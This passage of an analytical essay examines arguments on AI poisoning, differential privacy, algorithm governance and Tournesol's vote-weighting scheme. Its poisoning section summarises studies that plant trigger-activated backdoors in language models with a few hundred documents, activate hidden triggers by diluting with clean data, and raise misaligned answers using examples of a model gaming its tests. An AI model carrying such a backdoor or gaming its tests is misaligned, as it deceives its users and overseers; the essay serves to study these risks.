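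The bounds also describe the worst case. In the poisoning proof, honest users can form two tight groups far apart. In the gradient example, an honest error of 100 consists of tiny errors in 100 million coordinates. Ten poisoners pushing the same way would have nearly identical vectors, while honest errors would be almost at right angles to one another, so a defence that compared directions could catch the poisoners. They could disguise themselves with random noise, but that would leave less of each vector's length for the push. Setting Δ to √d in the poisoning bound ignores this. However, the paper cites evidence that extreme gradients are common in language data, which makes poison harder to recognise.

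El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that training can resist poisoning when most users are honest and each supplies plenty of data from the same distribution. Their case therefore depends on how much real users' data differs, which they don't measure for any large model.

Developers now filter web pages and train partly on synthetic data written by other models, which weakens the premise that accuracy requires unvetted text. El-Mhamdi and colleagues expected that restricting models to high-quality data would greatly reduce performance. Their argument is stronger for recommenders, because a system has to learn from users to predict what they will do.

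The claim about memorisation also looks too strong. Google trained its largest Gemma 2 model, which has 27 billion parameters, on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is about 480 tokens per parameter, far too many for the model to store them all. Google's later Gemma models reproduced less of their training text than earlier ones. But a model may still need to memorise rare facts, and the evidence on privacy suggests this matters.

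### Experiments with poisoned data

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether larger models are harder to poison. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more clean text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Here, the trigger made the model produce gibberish.

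One hundred documents weren't enough for models of any size, but 250 were enough for all of them. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

This supports El-Mhamdi and colleagues' conclusion more than their reasoning. Their poisoning bound depends on the poisoners' share of users. If the parameters and the honest users both increase twentyfold while the number of poisoners stays the same, the bound (with Δ² = d) falls to about a twentieth of its previous value. Yet the attack worked just as well on larger models, probably because honest text hardly ever contains the trigger and so does almost nothing to counteract the poisoned text. Mean estimation may be the wrong way to measure this kind of attack, because a backdoor can leave almost all of a model's behaviour unchanged.

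Souly and colleagues did not test whether these backdoors would survive later safety training. In a separate experiment, they found that more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. They also poisoned fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, so that a trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. In its account of the study, Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because defenders can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has acted. It also says the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours.

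*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) proved a direct link between a model's size and its vulnerability to poisoned data for linear and logistic regression. Without defences, an attacker can produce any model they want with a single poisoned data point. Hoang therefore considered two standard defences. One shortens any gradient that is too long, and the other replaces the average of the gradients with their geometric median, the point whose total distance to all the gradients is smallest.

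With H honest data points, P poisoned ones and D parameters, he showed that these defences can fail once

D ≥ 169H²/P².

If there are 100 honest data points for every poisoned one, then once a model has about 1.7 million parameters, poisoners can choose any values for those parameters and make training stop there if it reaches them. This works because, in high dimensions, the gradient from an honest point is nearly at right angles to the direction of the correct answer, so each honest point provides little guidance. Poisoners can aim their gradients precisely, which gives each poisoned point roughly √D times the influence of an honest one, where D is the number of parameters.

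The theorem assumes that honest data are spread evenly in all directions, and it requires at least 6,272 · D · ln D honest points. At the 1.7-million threshold, that is about 150 billion honest points and 1.5 billion poisoned ones. Hoang has a variant for smaller datasets, and the constants are probably larger than they need to be, but the proof is still far from showing that 250 poisoned documents are enough. He discusses neural networks only informally. His experiments with simple image classifiers suggest using fewer dimensions as a practical remedy, which gives attackers less to exploit but also limits what the model can learn.

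Diluting the poison with clean data, another apparent remedy, can backfire. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned only on these lists, never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, it answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the name, and never in response to the control prompts.

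Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists provide a contrast. When every example contains both the number task and the name, nothing shows which one goes with German. The clean lists indicate that it is the name. Unrelated clean data didn't have this effect on their own. In another experiment, the team mixed examples of a model gaming its tests with clean examples. Under the system prompt that had accompanied the poisoned examples, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7%.

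These were small models, and in the German experiment the poisoned lists made up almost 5% of the data, a much larger share than in Souly and colleagues' study. But the results show that a dataset that has no effect alone may become harmful in a mixture, so checking datasets one at a time may miss the danger. They also show that synthetic data can be unsafe, since a model wrote the poisoned lists and they looked harmless.

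### What privacy costs

Google's VaultGemma is the best test so far of the claim about privacy. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained this language model, which has 1 billion parameters, under differential privacy from the start. At each training step, they capped the length of every example's gradient and added random noise, which limited the influence of any single example. The guarantee was ε ≤ 2, with a δ of about one in ten billion.

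When Sinha and colleagues prompted VaultGemma with the beginnings of about a million training samples, they detected no memorised text. But on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 11.24%, against 39.75% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size without its privacy protection. The gap was much smaller on SIQA, a test of social common sense, where the scores were 46.16% and 49.28%. Sinha and colleagues judged that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. The comparison with Gemma 3 may exaggerate how much performance private training loses, since VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 training data and much of Gemma 2's design.

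The loss of factual knowledge fits the idea that accuracy partly depends on memorisation. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found something similar when they fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles newer than its original training data. They had the model write articles on recent AI topics and checked the claims automatically. Without differential privacy, 37.7% of the claims were correct. This fell to 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, the stricter setting. The model had scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 it had learned nothing measurable about these topics. The models trained with privacy made up false claims about what they had failed to learn, rather than leaving it out.

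El-Mhamdi and colleagues wrote that no large AI model could be both differentially private and accurate. VaultGemma shows that a private model can be useful, but it doesn't contradict their bound, because it protects sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than people. Its 13 trillion training tokens form nearly 13 billion sequences, or about 13 for every parameter. Protecting everything each person wrote would leave far fewer units to average over, and a trillion-parameter model would have far more parameters than there are people.

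They had also warned that protecting each piece of data separately gives little privacy to someone who repeats a secret. At ε = 3, the factor e³ is about 20, but in the simplest worst-case calculation, five repetitions increase it to e¹⁵, or more than 3 million. Google included some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately. At ε = 2, the same calculation for seven copies gives e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, though more careful accounting would give a lower figure.

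Even a perfect privacy guarantee for each user wouldn't cover what other people reveal about them. Parents discuss their children in emails, and a DNA sample reveals a lot about the donor's relatives. Differential privacy limits what a model learns from your data, but it can't stop the model from learning about you from the data of many other people. El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that privacy has to be treated as a collective problem.

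## Who should control algorithms

The company that owns an algorithm usually decides how much accuracy a model should give up to protect privacy, or which subjects a recommender should promote. Hoang treats this as a problem of algorithmic governance, meaning who sets the goals and rules of an influential algorithm, and by what procedure. He doesn't think a company can avoid the problem by staying neutral. A search engine that receives the query "vaccination" has to put some page first, and a feed that leaves a subject out makes it mute news. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2022) point out in *Tournesol* that even if only one recommendation in a thousand concerned an important and disputed subject, there would be millions of such decisions a day.

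They object that companies make these decisions alone and out of sight. For years, TikTok employees had a "heating" button that could make any video go viral, and it determined 1–2% of all recommendations. This shows how much discretion a company can hide, but not that anyone used it for political ends.

### What happened at Google

Hoang attacked corporate self-regulation in a 2021 YouTube video, also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Google's ethics is alarming*. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, had recently left the company after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Hoang said Google was going after employees who raised ethical concerns while it built models at least six times the size of OpenAI's. He expected Google to deploy them worldwide before any internal safety or ethical tests, and with no possibility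 of an external audit. He called this "a worst-case scenario in terms of AI Safety governance" and blamed a race that law and public pressure were doing too little to slow.

Several Forum readers objected to how he told the story. One said he had reduced it to Google firing two people for criticising AI. This reader wanted him to mention that Google had asked for the paper to cover research on reducing the harms it described, that Gebru had told colleagues to stop writing diversity documents, and that Google accused Mitchell of sharing company correspondence with outsiders. Another found the video "quite sensationalist" and noted that Google denied firing Gebru. A third didn't want Google's researchers to be afraid of speaking up, but doubted that the team's founders had been right for the job.

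The two accounts of Gebru's departure are closer than the words "fired" and "resigned" suggest. Fortune (2020) reported that she had told an executive she would resign after a transition period if Google wouldn't address her concerns. Google said her conditions included that it name everyone it had consulted about the paper. It rejected them and accepted her resignation with immediate effect, without the transition period, citing an email she had sent to an internal mailing list.

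Google fired Mitchell. According to *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021), the company said she had removed confidential documents and other employees' private data from its network. Mitchell said Google had locked her out after she used software to search emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru.

The critics were right that Hoang should have included Google's side. But his argument about governance doesn't depend on Google's motives. The company was deciding whether its own researchers could publish criticism of a technology it was developing, and that was a conflict of interest even if all its objections to the paper were sound.

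El Mhamdi had a similar dispute with Google, where he worked part-time alongside a university post. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of an April 2023 New York Times article, says that Google refused in January 2022 to let him publish a paper on the security and privacy risks of the largest models. Reviewers asked for substantial changes, but he refused to make them and released the paper through École Polytechnique. He resigned in 2023, citing in part "research censorship". The Times added that an executive presentation at Google later included a warning about similar privacy violations.

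Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), which reprints a Bloomberg investigation, gives a milder account. In it, Google questioned his participation in the research under its name, and he volunteered to drop the affiliation so that he wouldn't have to defend the work internally. Both accounts could be true, since he may have offered to drop the affiliation to avoid the review. His reasons for leaving also went beyond the paper. He told Bloomberg that Google refused to engage directly with ethical AI issues. Google told both outlets that responsible AI remained a top priority, and neither article quotes a reply to his specific complaint.

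Google's launch of its chatbot Bard in March 2023 is better evidence for Hoang's view because it was a decision about a product. Two internal reviewers recommended against releasing Bard. According to people who spoke to the Times, Jen Gennai, who ran Google's responsible innovation group, removed that recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the review, and that reviewers weren't supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead. She told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders had made the decision. Google did test Bard, so Hoang was wrong to expect no internal tests, but the reviewers had no power to stop the release.

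### Audits, pauses and a choice of feeds

Hoang wants outsiders to be able to audit influential algorithms. An audit can reveal what a system promotes or how easily it leaks data, but the company still chooses the system's goal unless a regulator can act on the findings. In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. This gives outsiders a role, as Hoang wanted, but the commitment is voluntary and the companies hire the auditors themselves. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until a month after the deadline.

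Hoang and El Mhamdi also favour a moratorium on the rushed deployment of large models, because they think nobody can make such models secure. El Mhamdi told the Times that the risks of modern AI "highly exceeded" its benefits, and said, "It's premature deployment." This moratorium would be narrower than the six-month pause in development that more than 1,000 researchers and industry leaders called for in 2023, because laboratories could still build and study models that they weren't yet allowed to release.

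In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The pause on releases is close to what Hoang and El Mhamdi want, but Anthropic set the terms and can change them, so the objection to companies deciding alone still stands.

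Another proposal, algorithmic pluralism, would take some decisions away from the companies by letting users choose among recommenders supplied by different parties. The Tournesol association signed Le Monde's *For Algorithmic Pluralism!* (2024), an open letter whose other signatories included the president of France's telecoms regulator and the heads of Radio France and Arte France. The signatories wanted users to be able to configure their own recommendation and moderation, and third parties to be able to offer features on existing social networks. They compared this to telecoms, where regulators already make operators connect to one another. They warned against replacing the platforms' economic power with administrative power held by the state. Several signatories run media companies, which could gain from feeds that the platforms don't control.

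A French parliamentary inquiry recommended a pluralism obligation in September 2025, a year after the letter. The letter had many prominent signatories, and there were other campaigns for the same reform, so the timing does not show whether Tournesol influenced the recommendation.

Pluralism would help Tournesol reach people, who currently have to visit its website or install a browser extension. But pluralism doesn't fit easily with Hoang's argument that everyone has a stake in what other people see. If most users chose the feed that held their attention best, important subjects would still get little attention. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) includes proposals that combine individual and collective choice. Users could select among audited algorithms or write their own, communities could publish feeds based on shared values, and a daily ballot could set temporary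 priorities, such as more local news. A ballot comes closer to what Hoang wants, because the result also changes what the losing side sees.

### How Tournesol turns judgements into scores

Tournesol is Hoang's attempt to make recommendation a collective decision, but anyone can open an account, including people who want to sabotage the scores. Suppose nine contributors give a video a score of 50 and one gives it −1,000. The average falls to −55, but the median, which is the middle score when they are put in order, is still 50. If one person opens ten hostile accounts against nine honest ones, however, the median is −1,000. A median protects against extreme scores only while honest people hold most of the votes.

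Hoang and colleagues therefore begin by assigning voting rights. An account with an email address from a trusted domain, such as a university that gives each person one address, starts with a trust of 0.8. Other accounts start at zero, but contributors can vouch that someone is a real person with a single active account. If pₘ is person m's starting trust, and each voucher n has trust tₙ and has vouched for kₙ people, then

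tₘ = min(1, pₘ + 0.8 · Σ tₙ/(kₙ + 5)).

Someone with a Gmail address gets a trust score of about 0.11 if one person vouches for them and that person has a score of 0.8 and has vouched for nobody else. Fake accounts that vouch only for one another get no trust, because trust has to start from a trusted address. Hoang and colleagues prove that one person's vouches cannot add more than four times that person's own trust to the system.

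Accounts with no trust still get a small vote. If the people who publicly judged a video have a total trust of T, the software can give out at most 2 + 0.1T in extra voting weight on that video. Suppose the nine honest contributors in the example have trusted addresses and the ten hostile accounts have no trust. T is then 7.2, so the hostile accounts share 2.72 votes, or about 0.27 each, and the weighted median returns to 50. A thousand hostile accounts would still share only 2.72 votes. The protection is weaker for videos that few people have judged, because it takes three contributors with trusted addresses to be sure of outweighing a crowd of untrusted accounts.

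In the second step, the software turns each contributor's comparisons into scores. It uses a version of the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates strengths from paired contests, much as chess ratings do. The slider runs from −10 to 10, and the model finds the scores that best explain where the contributor put it, while pulling them slightly towards zero. If someone has made only one comparison, the two videos' scores are 10 points apart when the slider is at one end, but only about 1.7 apart when it is halfway from the centre to that end. Moving the slider further towards a video never lowers that video's score.

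The third step puts different people's scores on a common scale. A contributor who compares only excellent documentaries will give some of them low scores, while someone who compares mostly poor videos may give a mediocre one a high score. The software stretches and shifts each person's scores using videos that others have also judged. To save computing time and reduce noise, it first aligns the scores of up to 100 of the most active contributors with sufficient trust, then fits everyone else's scores to theirs. Hoang and colleagues accept weaker security in this step to gain accuracy.

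The software combines the scores in the fourth step, but it doesn't use a plain median. If contributor n has a vote of wₙ and a score of xₙ, and we ignore its allowance for uncertain scores, it chooses the value z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ wₙ|z − xₙ|, with L = 0.1.

The second term alone would give a weighted median. The first pulls the result towards zero, so one full vote can move it by at most 0.1. If a single person with a full vote gives a video a 3, a plain median would also be 3, but Tournesol's result is 0.1. Ten people who agree on 3 bring it to 1. Tournesol displays scores on a scale from −100 to 100, where 3 appears as 95, 1 as 71 and 0.1 as 10. Because contributors mostly pick good videos, the software shifts the scale beforehand so that an unjudged video ranks near the bottom 15% of judged ones.

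### How democratic is it?

Tournesol is more open than YouTube in that anyone can read its code and download its public judgements, but its team still writes the rules. Its managers choose the trusted email domains by hand, though Hoang and colleagues list making this process collaborative as future work. They also admit that most people don't have an address at a trusted domain. The software can't distinguish ten retired nurses with Gmail addresses from ten fake accounts, so it limits both groups' votes in the same way. But if only one or two untrusted people judge a video, each can get almost a full vote.

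Unlike an election, Tournesol also gives a secret vote half the weight of a public one. Contributors can judge a video privately, which is useful if it criticises their employer or government. Hoang and colleagues regard private judgements as a vulnerability because outsiders can't audit them. That security concern is reasonable, but halving these votes takes influence away from people who have good reason to fear retaliation.

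Tournesol's biggest weakness is that its contributors can't represent the billions of people who use YouTube. By August 2023, more than 7,000 volunteers had made over 137,000 comparisons of more than 27,000 videos. That is about 20 comparisons each on average, and they were adding about 2,000 a week. Tournesol doesn't need to judge everything, but if those videos lasted 20 minutes on average, YouTube users, who upload 500 hours of video a minute, would upload the same amount in about 18 minutes.

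No one chose Tournesol's contributors to be representative. In early 2021, *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk* described the project as a database of expert judgements and invited academics to join with their institutional addresses. On its browser extension page, Tournesol now appeals for "a very large panel of citizens". If many of them come from Hoang's audience, French speakers will be overrepresented, although the platform also makes recommendations in English and German.

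The scoring method can make this imbalance worse. If three people with full votes all give a German video a 3, and thirty do the same for a French one, the German video scores 29 and the French one 95, even though every rating was identical. Separate lists for each language would avoid that comparison, but videos on any subject that interests few contributors can still score lower for the same reason.

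Hoang acknowledged the problem of bias to VentureBeat, but argued that a crowd was still a sensible replacement for a system that put advertising income first. He said contributors to the project were looking for ways to raise the influence of under-represented groups to that of dominant ones. This could help small groups, but if a group has only three participants, the software would treat their personal tastes as the view of everyone like them. It also can't give weight to people who never signed up.

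Even a representative crowd can be wrong. For example, 27 of 30 people judging a persuasive video about a food supplement might like it, while the other three, all doctors, know that the dose it recommends is dangerous. With equal votes, the 27 win. For a weighted median to match the doctors' judgment, each doctor would need more than nine votes. The separate reliability criterion may not help, since the same 27 people can vote on that too.

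Hoang's team has considered giving experts more weight, depending on the video, and showing the votes of groups such as journalists and subject specialists separately. Contributors might also vouch for one another's qualifications. A commenter on *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk* suggested letting users dispute ratings and giving more weight to those who explain theirs. A member of the team replied that the current algorithms were "by no means a final solution" and said they hoped the data would encourage research on better ones.

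Each of these ideas would help the doctors, but giving experts more weight would move Tournesol away from equal votes, and someone would have to decide who counts as an expert. Tournesol would also have to avoid helping attackers, since three doctors and three trolls affect a median in the same way if their scores are far from the rest. More data, which Hoang says Tournesol "desperately" needs, would improve its coverage, but if ten times as many people voted on the supplement video in the same proportions, the doctors would still lose by 270 votes to 30.
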